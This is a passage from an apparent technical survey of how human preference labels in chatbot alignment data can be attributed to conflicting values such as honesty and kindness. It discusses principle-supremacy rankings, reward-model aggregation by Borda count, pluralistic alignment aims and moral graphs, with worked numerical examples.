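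People are more likely to let one value decide when information takes effort to find. A rater with two long replies and a quota to meet may stop at the first clear difference, such as a factual error. Raters can also be instructed to check for safety first and consider style only if both replies are safe. When people treat a value as absolute, such as not revealing a private address, they will let it decide whenever it applies. In all these cases, the deciding value depends on the pair of replies or the instructions, so a developer may be able to predict it.

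There is much less evidence that people switch between values at random, judging by honesty on one occasion and by kindness on the next for no reason in the situation. Elimination by aspects and most mixture models that assign a class to each judgment assume such switching. Changes in mood or attention could cause it, but testing for it requires the same person to judge the same pair many times.

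A developer could test this more cheaply by adapting the war dilemma. For a few hundred prompts, raters would choose among several replies ranging from blunt to gentle, with the intermediate ones trading a little honesty for a little kindness. Varying how much honesty each step gives up would show whether a rater weighs the two values against each other or follows a fixed rule, such as always choosing the middle reply.

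## How attribution reveals or hides conflicts between values

A judgment involves a value conflict when two values the person cares about favour different responses. In the story example, honesty and usefulness favour the plain reply P while kindness favours the warm reply Q, so a person who picks P gives up something they care about.

The same labels can also come from disagreement between people who are not torn, from one person changing their mind, or from indifference, when no value favours either response. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate the difference between conflict and indifference with a runaway trolley. Someone may be unable to decide whether it should spare their mother or 1,000 other people because strong values favour each option, whereas someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag has no reason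 to prefer either. A person in conflict who is forced to answer may do so arbitrarily, which misleads whoever fits a model to the answers. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) adds that treating all disagreement as noise encourages developers to average it away, when they need to know where it came from.

### How single attribution hides a conflict

Shared attribution gives a simple way to measure conflict. One total sums the contributions in favour of a response, and another sums those against it. The difference between the two totals is the score gap, and the smaller total shows how much the person has to override.

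| Pair | Total for | Total against | Score gap | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| One response leads by 0.5 on all three values | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| X (honest but cold) and Y (kind but evasive) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two nearly identical responses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Labels alone can't separate the first pair from the second, or the third from the fourth, but the conflict column does.

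Single attribution never records a value that favors the losing response, so the measure of conflict is always 0. Conflict can then appear only as a difference between groups of judgments, which is an unreliable sign of it. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs in which one response is more honest and the other is kinder, and the more honest one wins 70 times. A rule like Kim and Lee's, which assigns each pair to the value on which the winner leads most, assigns 70 pairs to honesty and 30 to kindness. Suppose a second dataset has 70 pairs that differ only in honesty and 30 that differ only in kindness, and the better response always wins. The rule gives the same counts for both datasets, although every judgment in the first involved a conflict and none in the second did.

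The reverse mistake is to treat a conflict between datasets as a conflict within individuals. LMArena users and Anthropic's annotators have opposite preferences about refusals, but this doesn't show that any individual user or annotator was torn between values.

### Comparing a label with a list of principles

Buyl and colleagues look for conflicts inside each pair. They start from a list of principles, which are written instructions such as "be helpful" or "reject cruelty", and ask which response each principle favours. For a pair y and y′, Pref_c is 1 if principle c favours y, −1 if it favours y′, and 0 if it favours neither. Pref_a records the choice of annotator a in the same way. Every pair then falls into one of three categories:

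- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and no principle favours the other.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour different responses, so that Pref_c · Pref_c′ = −1 for some c and c′.
- Indifference: every principle has a value of 0.

The categories depend only on the principles, not on what the annotator chose, so a pair can count as a conflict even if the annotator cares about only one of the principles. The categories therefore measure conflict between instructions rather than whether anyone felt torn.

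Buyl and colleagues compare annotators with judges, who also have to apply general principles that point in different directions. They call the annotator's freedom to decide "discretion". When the principles agree and the annotator chooses the other response anyway, they call the discretion arbitrary. When the principles conflict, they ask which ones the annotator sides with. The supremacy of c over c′ is

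PS(c over c′) = Pr(Pref_a · Pref_c = 1, given that Pref_c · Pref_c′ = −1 and Pref_a ≠ 0).

The supremacy of c over c′ is the fraction of their disagreements in which the annotator chooses the response that c favours. The two supremacies for any pair of principles sum to 1. A principle is absolute if the annotator always chooses the response it favours when it conflicts with any other principle.

To turn these comparisons into a ranking, the method gives each principle a priority weight w_c, much as chess ratings summarise the results of many games. It picks the weights that maximise

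Σ f(c, c′) · [PS(c over c′) · log σ(w_c − w_c′) + PS(c′ over c) · log σ(w_c′ − w_c)],

where the sum covers all pairs of principles and f(c, c′) is how often the two conflict. This is the Bradley-Terry model with principles in place of responses. With only two principles, one that wins 75% of the conflicts gets a weight higher by log 3, or about 1.1. Absolute principles get infinite weight, and principles that always lose get negative infinite weight.

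### What the two safety datasets contain

Buyl and colleagues applied this to 2,354 test pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early dataset, and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Neither comes with a full list of principles, so they used 21 from an earlier project on writing principles with the public. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judge each pair on each principle separately. They gave it the responses in both orders, allowed it to answer that neither was better, and left out pairs on which its answer depended on the order (0.7% in one dataset and 3% in the other).

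The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, they agreed or none favored either response, and each principle favored neither response in more than half of the pairs. The HH-RLHF annotators treated no principle as absolute. They sided most with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, and least with being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, as one would expect from people judging harmlessness.

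The result is more surprising for the pairs on which the principles agreed. The table shows how often each kind of judge chose the response that the principles did not favor.

| Judge | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Two reward models trained on each dataset | 22–23% | 13–14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o's figures are low because it was compared with its own verdicts on the principles. Calling the human annotators' labels "arbitrary" may be too harsh. Razeghi suggests that labels that go against the consensus misread or ignore the principles, but a consensus can consist of a single principle. If only "be helpful" favours a response and the other 20 principles favour neither, an annotator told to judge harm should set helpfulness aside, and may choose the other response for a good reason. PKU-SafeRLHF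 shows that the criterion matters, because its annotators also judged helpfulness and safety separately, and went against the consensus 20.0% of the time on helpfulness but 14.0% on safety. Carelessness probably explains some of the remaining disagreement.

The priorities also changed between stages of training. Buyl and colleagues measured the share of principle pairs that two judges rank in opposite orders, which would be about 50% for unrelated rankings. On HH-RLHF, the two reward models ranked 14% and 21% of pairs in the opposite order from the annotators. For the chatbots trained with those reward models, the shares were 71% and 44%, slightly higher than before that training. A reward model can apparently learn how annotators resolve conflicts without the chatbot learning it too. But the researchers asked the chatbots to compare fixed pairs, and Razeghi points out that such tests can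 miss how a chatbot resolves a conflict in its own replies, where it can also refuse or ask for clarification.

### When a third principle decides

Supremacy counts a win for a principle whenever the annotator chooses the response it favours, even if the annotator chose it for another reason. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user wants to find a rich man to use for his money. The annotator preferred a reply that questioned this plan over one that suggested a different use of the user's time. According to GPT-4o, five principles favoured the chosen reply, including "avoid harm" and "protect free speech", and two favoured the other, "avoid professional advice" and "avoid human-like identity". Pairing each of the five with each of the two turns this one choice into ten wins. One of them is a win for "protect free speech" over "avoid human-like identity", although probably neither principle decided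 the annotator's choice.

Such errors may not cancel out. Suppose a reader gives honesty a weight of 3, kindness 1 and brevity 0, and each principle counts as +1 or −1. In each of 100 pairs of responses, one is briefer and the other is kinder.

| Number of pairs | The briefer response is | Its score gap | It wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | more honest, less kind | 3 − 1 = +2 | 88% |
| 20 | less honest, less kind | −3 − 1 = −4 | 2% |

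The briefer response wins about 71 times, so the supremacy of brevity over kindness is 0.71. With kindness set at 0, the priority weights are 2.4 for honesty and 0.75 for brevity. Both measures rank brevity above kindness because brevity usually appears alongside honesty, but this reader doesn't care about brevity at all. Between two equally honest responses, the reader would choose the briefer one over the kinder one only 27% of the time.

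One fix is to calculate a principle's supremacy only from pairs on which every other principle favors neither option. This isolates the principle from the others but may leave few pairs when the list of principles is long. Another fix is to estimate all the weights together by fitting the additive model as a logistic regression, with Pref_c in place of each lead.

In the example, the 88% and 2% correspond to score gaps of 2 and −4. The regression therefore has to satisfy

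w_honesty + (w_brevity − w_kindness) = 2

−w_honesty + (w_brevity − w_kindness) = −4

so honesty has a weight of 3 and brevity counts for 1 less than kindness, which is correct. These pairs can't show whether the reader likes kindness or dislikes brevity, because the briefer response is always the less kind one. Adding pairs that differ in only one of the two would settle this.

The regression can adjust only for principles on the list. Another HH-RLHF user asks for help inventing work experience for a résumé, and the annotator prefers a reply that challenges the user over one that offers to help. None of the 21 principles is about helping someone deceive an employer. GPT-4o labelled "avoid professional advice" as favouring the chosen reply and "be helpful" as favouring the other, so "avoid professional advice" gets credit that probably belongs to an unlisted principle.

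### What the three-way labels leave out

The labels 1, 0 and −1 also omit how far apart the responses are. Suppose someone gives honesty and kindness equal weight, but in the available pairs the kinder response leads by 2 on kindness and trails by only 1 on honesty. The person picks the kinder response in 73% of these conflicts, so kindness seems to have a higher priority despite the equal weights. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) also defines a conflict by opposite signs, but starts from numerical scores on each objective, which show the size of each difference. Its method for choosing which pairs to label often picks conflicted pairs. A chatbot cannot agree with every objective on such a pair, so its errors there tend to be large, and the paper suggests that these pairs can be useful for training.

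Asking the judge to rate how much two replies differ would be better than replacing its verdicts with its probabilities. A judge can be 99% sure that one reply is slightly kinder, so its confidence doesn't measure the size of the difference.

The judge also has discretion, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on principles that models had proposed to explain people's choices. When two models both rated a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured only about 73% of the time. A single model gave the same answer about 81% of the time when asked again, so only part of the disagreement between models is noise.

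Errors of this kind can create conflicts. Suppose five principles favour the same response, and the judge reverses each verdict independently 5% of the time. There is a 23% chance that at least one verdict is reversed, turning a consensus into a conflict. Errors can also hide real conflicts, so it is hard to know whether 15–20% is too high or too low.

The share of conflict also depends on the list of principles. Adding a principle can create a conflict but cannot remove one, because principles that already disagree will still disagree. Two of the 21 principles are almost opposites: one puts the common good above individual preferences, and the other puts individual liberty above collective welfare. The source of the list matters too. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) searched two datasets for words related to several themes. Fairness appeared in 0.7% of annotators' reasons for particular choices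 in HelpSteer2, but in 11.5% of responses to a general survey about AI in PRISM. For tone, the figures were 3.6% and 25.5%. A list based on the survey would therefore include principles that annotators rarely mention when they compare real responses. Researchers who report a share of conflict should also publish the list and show how the share changes when they remove or merge principles.

### Newer measurements

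In *JudgeProfile*, the largest recent study of this kind, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models judge 50,013 response pairs, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. They separated perception (how a judge compares the responses on each attribute) from prioritization (how much each attribute affects the judge's overall choice). For each judge, they fitted a joint regression with one weight per attribute to predict its overall choices.

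Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. (This figure excludes two judges that strongly favoured a response because of its position, and counts only verdicts that stayed the same when the responses were swapped.) For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two replies about home workouts. All 19 found one reply more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other more insightful. The judges saw the same conflict between specificity and insight but resolved it differently. Attributing each verdict to a single value would credit some to specificity and others to insight, and hide the judges' agreement on both.

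Cao and colleagues found that the fitted weights differed between judges but stayed stable for each judge when the data was split in half. Refitting the weights to the datasets' own labels, without changing any attribute verdicts, raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. So the way judges resolve conflicts affects their overall verdicts, and a developer can adjust it.

Among judges who chose different winners, this agreement was 91.5% on harmfulness but only 64.2% on factual accuracy, which is among the attributes that affect choices most. The attribute verdicts are three-way, so they don't record strength. Results were similar in a test with people, where seven raters agreed on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute comparisons. But the test used only 21 cases, picked because models had disagreed about them.

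Clifford and colleagues compared two rules for resolving conflicts between principles. Under a majority vote, every relevant principle counts equally. Under a priority vote, the relevant principle with the best record decides alone, which is a form of single attribution. Using the same principles, the two rules chose the same response 83% of the time and predicted people's choices about equally well, at 60.7% and 60.1%. The comparison was unfair to priority voting because they had selected the principles to suit majority voting, but it shows that similar accuracy can hide disagreement on a sixth of the pairs. When they gave a language model the list and let it decide how to apply the principles, it agreed with the majority vote 73% of the time. A list of principles without weights or a rule for combining them therefore leaves many conflicts unresolved.

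People can also supply the missing information. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proposes treating principles as voters and notes that scoring one pair against several of them takes little effort. In PKU-SafeRLHF, people already label helpfulness and safety separately, which shows directly when they think the more helpful response is the less safe one. Flanigan and Si suggest letting people report that they are undecided. In their simulations, this considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn someone's preferences, even when the same answer covered both conflict and indifference.

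Some conflicts between values don't appear in any single comparison. Flanigan and Si give the example of someone who wants the trolley to save as many people as possible but also wants the overall rule not to harm any protected group disproportionately. Whom to spare in one case then depends on whom the rule spares in others. They prove that no number of comparisons between individual cases can reveal the strongest priorities of this kind. A person who wants a chatbot to be even-handed across many political questions may have a similar priority, and attributing their separate judgments to values wouldn't recover it.

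### Training on one value at a time

Even if a developer attributes every judgment correctly, training on one value may change how a model handles the others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested this with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained four open models on one value at a time, using either preference pairs or synthetic conversations. They then measured how often the trained models followed each of the 66 values in scenarios where two values conflicted.

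If a model follows a value at rate a before training and a′ afterwards, the shift is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ is at least a, and (a′ − a) / a if it is lower.

Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on preference pairs and measured how much its adherence to each value shifted. A shift of 0.5 means that training closed half of the gap to following the value perfectly, and −1 means that the model stopped following it. The average shift on the trained value was 0.33. On other values, the average size of the shift, ignoring its direction, was 0.18, more than half as large as the intended effect, and one value fell by 0.79.

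They also tried to predict these side effects before training. One method compares the meanings of two values' written descriptions. Another compares the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each value, this method finds how the activations differ between responses that support the value and responses that oppose it, then checks whether the differences for two values are similar. Predictions from the best activation-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured shifts, compared with 0.05 for predictions from descriptions. A developer therefore can't tell from the names or definitions of two values whether training on one will affect the other. Activations are a much better guide, but they still leave most of the variation unexplained.

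A further experiment tested whether 64 models, each trained on six values, kept to those values after a reply violating them was inserted into the conversation. Models whose six values had more similar activations tended to keep to them better (a correlation of 0.43), while how similar the values' descriptions were had no significant effect.

Some of the side effects may come from how the preference data was prepared. A language model, given Buyl and colleagues' prompt, was used to find pairs in which one response clearly served a value better, and each pair was then assigned to at most one value. If the more honest response in a pair is also colder, assigning the pair to honesty trains the model to be colder too. Attributing the pair to honesty alone hides the conflict with warmth, so the side effect looks like a connection between values inside the model.

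Two findings suggest that this is not the whole explanation. First, training on the synthetic conversations, which Liu and colleagues created for one value at a time, produced a similar pattern of side effects, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 between the two kinds of training. But they instructed the model that wrote the replies to put that value above everything else, so the replies may also have sacrificed other values. Second, computing the activations from the actual training pairs instead of general examples improved the predictions only slightly. If hidden conflicts in the pairs caused most of the side effects, the improvement would probably have been larger. A more direct check would be to count how often the preferred response in each value's dataset is better or worse than the rejected one on the other values, and see how well these counts predict the shifts.

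The study gives good reason to doubt that a developer can train a model for honesty without affecting its kindness, or the reverse. It doesn't show whether people weigh the two values together. Language models chose which response served each value and scored the trained models' behaviour, so the shifts it measured are changes in a network during training. A person might judge by honesty alone while a model trained on their choices also becomes colder, because honest replies in the data tend to be blunt. Another person might weigh both values in every judgment, and a model could still learn to vary one without the other.

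## What the choice means for AI that serves people who disagree

Developers who accept that people disagree still have to decide what a chatbot should do about it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three ways for AI to reflect the differing values of many people instead of one average. Under Overton pluralism, the AI presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, it faithfully follows a perspective that someone has specified. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

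When a writer asks about a weak story, an Overton chatbot would present both a blunt assessment and a gentle one. A steerable chatbot would be blunt if the writer asked for candour. A distributional chatbot would be blunt with some writers and gentle with others, each as often as people would be.

### What each aim needs from attribution

To show the range of views, a developer needs to know which views people hold, but not how many people hold each. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring coverage (the share of people's views that a response includes) and validity (the share of the included views that people support). Single attribution can lower both. Suppose some people put honesty first, some put kindness first, and others weigh the two together. A response that presents only the first two views has a coverage of two thirds. If everyone weighs the two together, the same response has zero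 coverage and zero validity.

Steering a chatbot toward one value requires knowing how that value interacts with others, since someone who asks for more honesty probably doesn't want the chatbot to abandon kindness. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a chatbot can respond to an instruction without following it faithfully. Suppose people who care most about honesty choose the blunt reply 70% of the time, and an instruction to value honesty moves the chatbot from 50% to 100%. The chatbot has moved in the right direction but is now 30 points from these people instead of 20. A model trained only on judgments credited to honesty could easily exaggerate like this, because its training data would include no cases in which kindness outweighed honesty. With shared attribution, a developer can raise the weight on honesty without changing the weight on kindness.

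For questions people have already answered, a developer can match how often they chose each response without attributing their judgments to particular values. Those frequencies may not be enough to predict what people will choose when a new option is added. In the earlier example, response X scores 4 on honesty and 0 on kindness, Y scores 0 and 4, and Z scores 3 on both. People split evenly between X and Y whether they weigh the two values equally or belong to two opposed camps. When Z is also available, 58% choose it if they weigh the values equally, but only 27% do if they belong to opposed camps. A developer who knows only the even split can't predict which share will choose Z.

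A model can also match the whole population while being wrong about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still predicts the overall rate of 50% correctly.

### Camps or ambivalence

Suppose a response's score measures how much good it does the person who receives it. For someone who weighs honesty and kindness equally, X and Y are each worth 2 and Z is worth 3. For someone who cares only about honesty, X is worth 4, Z is worth 3 and Y is worth 0.

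| How people judge | Everyone gets Z | Each person gets X or Y |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone weighs both values equally | 3 | 2 |
| Half care only about honesty, half only about kindness | 3 | 4, if each gets the right one |

A developer who mistakes ambivalent people for two camps will build an honest chatbot and a kind one, which leaves each person 1 point worse off than with Z. The opposite mistake also leaves each person 1 point worse off, because everyone gets Z instead of their best response.

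If the developer thinks the camps are real with probability p, tailored responses are worth 4p + 2(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 3 only when p is above one half. This assumes that the chatbot always identifies a user's camp correctly. The wrong response is worth nothing to a user, so even if the camps are certainly real, the chatbot has to identify the right camp more than 75% of the time to do better than Z. Developers have reason to be cautious about tailoring, because the personal weights that researchers have fitted so far improve predictions of people's choices only slightly.

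People who switch between values are better served by a chatbot that asks what they want each time. If a user wants honesty half the time and kindness the other half, asking gives them 4, Z gives them 3, and remembering them as an "honesty person" gives them 2 on average.

Offering all three responses works in every case, because ambivalent people can take Z and members of the camps can take X or Y, but it gives everyone more to read. If a developer found an "honesty" class and a "kindness" class and therefore had an Overton chatbot offer only X and Y, ambivalent people would get 2.

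If the chatbot must give everyone the same response, Z is best whether people are ambivalent or divided, and the developer doesn't need to know which. This depends on Z being a good compromise. If Z scored only 1.5 on each value, even ambivalent people would be better off with X or Y.

### What one reward recovers from mixed data

Developers who fit a single reward model to everyone's judgments are combining people's values, whether they mean to or not. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if the data covers all pairs of responses evenly, the model ranks responses by their average probability of being preferred to the others, whatever hidden context influenced the judgments. A voting rule called the Borda count ranks options the same way.

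With two camps, Z wins 61% of its comparisons with the other two responses, and X and Y each win 44%. With ambivalent people, Z wins 73%, and X and Y each win 38%. The reward model therefore ranks Z first in both cases and treats the two camps as though they were ambivalent people.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain that this happens because the Borda count averages a response's percentile, meaning its position among all the responses, over contexts. Since no percentile can be above 100, a person for whom a response is vital counts little more than a person who slightly prefers it. In their college-admissions example, the information about Pell Grants therefore loses, although it does more good than harm overall. They add that giving less weight to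 extreme preferences may sometimes be wise, because following the people who hold them could be dangerous.

The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the honesty camp always marks X as better than Y and Z, and marks Y as better than Z a quarter of the time, although its members prefer Z. If the kindness camp answers sincerely, X now has the highest Borda count. The honesty camp gets 4 instead of 3, and the kindness camp gets nothing.

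Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, measuring how much of the variation in scores came from the responses themselves instead of from hidden context. In one version of the method, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data, and 53% for the two combined. The drop revealed the conflict between the two goals, although the method had no information about which instructions each annotator followed.

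They then used the range of scores to make a reward model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Judging each response by the bottom 1% of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by 2 points. A wide range is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which values conflict or whether the conflict is within people or between them.

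### What anonymous labels can and cannot support

A developer might prefer the response that does the most good on average to the one with the highest Borda count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives a reason to use the average. People's choices depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score in the kindness camp changes neither their choices nor the ranking by average score. But it makes the honesty camp look worse off whatever the chatbot does, which changes the response a developer would pick to help the worst-off group. The paper proves that weighted sums are essentially the only way to combine scores that avoids this problem. A method such as MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-served class, must therefore also assume where each class's scale begins.

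Anonymous labels can't reveal the ranking by average score, however many there are. Suppose people choose response M over response N 58% of the time. That could happen if everyone scores M higher by 0.34. It could also happen if 80% score M higher by 1 and 20% score N higher by 10, in which case N is better on average by 1.2.

The paper gives an example in which the Borda count favours a mediocre response. One third of people want long summaries, one third want short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones.

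| Summary | Long-summary group | Short-summary group | Medium-summary group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average and the highest Borda count. It wins only 50.3% of its comparisons, but a developer who picked the top-ranked response would still pick the wrong one. Unlike in the example with Z, the compromise is a bad choice here, because a medium summary gives most people very little of what they want.

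Borda counts also depend on which responses the developer compares. In another of the paper's examples, increasing the share of a third response in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. To see how common this is, the researchers estimated scores for the answers to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the ranking for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136 of them. Most rankings were stable, but a developer usually can't tell in advance which ones will be.

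A little information about annotators helps. If the developer knows that the same person made two judgments, even about different prompts, a model can learn how people's choices go together. Let q be the probability that a particular person picks X over Y, and m the average score gap. The method estimates how much the gap varies between people as

Var(q) / σ′(m)²,

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. It then uses this estimate to correct direct preference optimization (DPO).

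For ambivalent people, q is always 0.5, so the estimate is 0. For two camps, q is either 0.98 or 0.02, and the estimate is 3.7. The true variance for the camps is 16, because their gaps are +4 and −4. The estimate is too low because the formula is accurate only for small differences, but it still clearly separates the camps from the ambivalent people. Switchers also get 0 because their two answers are unrelated, so the estimate can't distinguish them from ambivalent people.

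A developer with much more information can recover the average exactly. Suppose every type of person judges every pair, and the developer keeps only the unanimous verdicts. When Z meets X, both camps choose Z with probability 0.27 × 0.95, or about 0.26, and both choose X with probability 0.73 × 0.05, or about 0.03. So Z wins 88% of the unanimous verdicts. That share is σ(2), where 2 is the sum of the camps' score gaps, −1 and +3. Dividing 2 by the number of camps gives the correct average of 1.

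The drawback is that the developer discards every disagreement, which is 71% of the data for Z and X and over 96% for X and Y. The paper proves that with more than three types of people, any loss that trains the chatbot directly from such data and reliably finds the right answer must discard the disagreements. A developer can avoid this by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this requires knowing the types.

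In a test with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, training on unanimous verdicts raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The researchers redrew the simulated verdicts on each pair until all three types agreed. Real annotators would often disagree, so collecting the same amount of unanimous data from them would cost far more.

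### A set of rewards that matches the disagreement

Halpern and colleagues avoid averaging. They fit a small set of reward functions, r₁ to r_k, with weights α₁ to α_k that sum to 1. Each function votes for the response it scores higher, and the set predicts that the share of people who prefer y to y′ will be the total weight of the functions that vote for y. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

E[(predicted share − actual share)²] ≤ ε,

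where E is the average over prompts and pairs of responses. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

A small set of functions is provably enough. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/ε and does not depend on the number of annotators. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (unless P = NP), so the method builds a set step by step. The first reward model learns the shares themselves, and each later model learns the remaining error. After each addition, the method readjusts all the weights.

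They tested this on four datasets in which several annotators, or in one case several scoring models, had judged each pair. Sets of two to four functions predicted the shares better than any single function that always sides with the majority could, and the improvement levelled off at about six functions. The single function is a weak baseline, though, because it always picks a side and so can't predict a 60–40 split. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model can, so it would be a fairer comparison.

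A developer can use the set for any of the three aims, by showing a response from each function, choosing the function that suits a user, or picking one at random according to the weights. It is tempting to read the functions as values, but the example of X, Y and Z shows why this would be a mistake. Suppose everyone weighs honesty and kindness equally, so that X and Y split evenly and Z beats each of them 73% of the time. Two quite different sets fit these rates perfectly:

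| Ranking, best first | Weight in set A | Weight in set B |
|---|---|---|
| Z, X, Y | 23% | 36.5% |
| Z, Y, X | 23% | 36.5% |
| X, Z, Y | 27% | 0 |
| Y, Z, X | 27% | 0 |
| X, Y, Z | 0 | 13.5% |
| Y, X, Z | 0 | 13.5% |

Both sets seem to contain groups that don't exist. Set A seems to contain an honesty camp and a kindness camp that together make up more than half the population, and Set B seems to contain people who dislike compromise. The sets also give different estimates of how many people would choose Z from all three responses (46% and 73%, when the true figure is 58%). Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that data on pairs can't settle such questions.

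The functions are therefore better for matching frequencies than for steering. A user who chose the function that ranks X first because they thought it stood for honesty might be choosing a pattern in the noise. Showing one response from each function is safer, as long as the developer doesn't present the responses as the views of actual groups.

### Asking which value is wiser

All of these methods infer values from choices and then set how much each person or value should count. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose asking people directly which value is wiser in a given situation. They define one value as wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the wiser value clarifies what really mattered about the other or balances the other with further values.

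Their procedure has four steps:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI should answer a difficult question, and asks what they would pay attention to when making such a choice.
2. It summarises the answers on a "values card". Two people who both say "honesty" may end up with different cards, one about admitting uncertainty and the other about speaking from the heart.
3. A language model writes short stories about someone who moves from one card's value to another's. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
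4. When most participants agree, an arrow joins the two cards. The resulting network is a "moral graph", and the PageRank algorithm, best known for ranking web pages, finds the wisest values for each situation.

In the story example, participants might agree that "give criticism the writer can use" is wiser than both "tell the plain truth" and "protect the writer's confidence". The chatbot would then follow that value, and nobody would have to decide how much weight to give honesty relative to kindness.

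Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three contentious questions, including how to advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. The graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. When shown where their own value had ended up, 89% of participants thought its position was fair.

This is encouraging, but the stories are a serious weakness. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so persuasive writing may explain some of the agreement. Choice-blindness experiments, in which people defended opinions they had never given, add to this concern. A good check would be to show some participants a story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction.

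The method also doesn't remove the need to weigh values against each other. A chatbot that follows "give criticism the writer can use" still has to decide how blunt to be, and a person rating its replies against that card would have to balance honesty and kindness. Some conflicts also have no wiser value that both sides accept. Klingefjord and colleagues left these conflicts, about 4% of cases, out of the graph, and they suggest voting or separate personalised models for cycles. If people really belong to two camps, a value that produces Z may win general approval even though each camp would be better served by a different response.

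The moral graph records what people endorse on reflection, which may differ from what moved them when they judged a pair of responses. It is therefore an alternative to attributing existing judgments to values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) builds on the idea by proposing structured descriptions of values for institutions as well as AI systems.

### Protecting minorities

Supporters of single attribution can argue that a developer has to find a minority before protecting it. Once a model has separated a kindness camp from the majority, the developer can check how well the chatbot serves that camp and give its members more weight. A developer who averages everyone's contributions into one set of weights can no longer see the camp.

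However, people in the groups that are easiest to identify may not agree with one another. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot responses on five qualities. Agreement about toxicity was low even among people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44). A chatbot that gave all conservatives the "conservative" response would therefore misrepresent many of them. Raters also marked as toxic 21% of the responses they considered emotionally aware, which a single label for each response would hide.

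Ali and colleagues found that training on all the individual ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority verdicts. Some of that gain may come from having more data, since the 1,761 responses received 5,475 ratings. Even so, the result gives developers little reason to discard disagreement before they know what caused it.

Shared attribution protects minorities best when each person has their own weights, because then nobody has to fit into a class. But the weights are hard to estimate for people who have made few judgments, and methods that fill the gaps with the population average pull unusual people towards the majority.

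The moral graph offers a different kind of protection, because a value can rise without many direct votes. "Informed autonomy", the most common value among participants who had considered an abortion, rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This is only one example. The moral graph would not protect an unpopular minority whose values others did not recognise as wise.

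### Legitimacy and privacy

Dividing people into groups has political appeal because groups can have representatives and bargain with each other, but people don't choose to join a class that an algorithm infers, and they may not recognise it. Shared attribution makes it possible to represent individuals instead. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns each annotator's weights on a few shared scores and uses them in a democratic jury stage. People might not accept a jury of predicted opinions, even if the predictions were accurate. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* similarly treats the choice of how to combine people's rewards as social and political, and warns against using a trained chatbot as evidence of what the public wants.

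Klingefjord and colleagues have the best evidence on legitimacy, because they asked participants what they thought of the process. Participants rated it higher than one in which people vote on short written principles. But the participants were all American, and they judged a graph, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on it.

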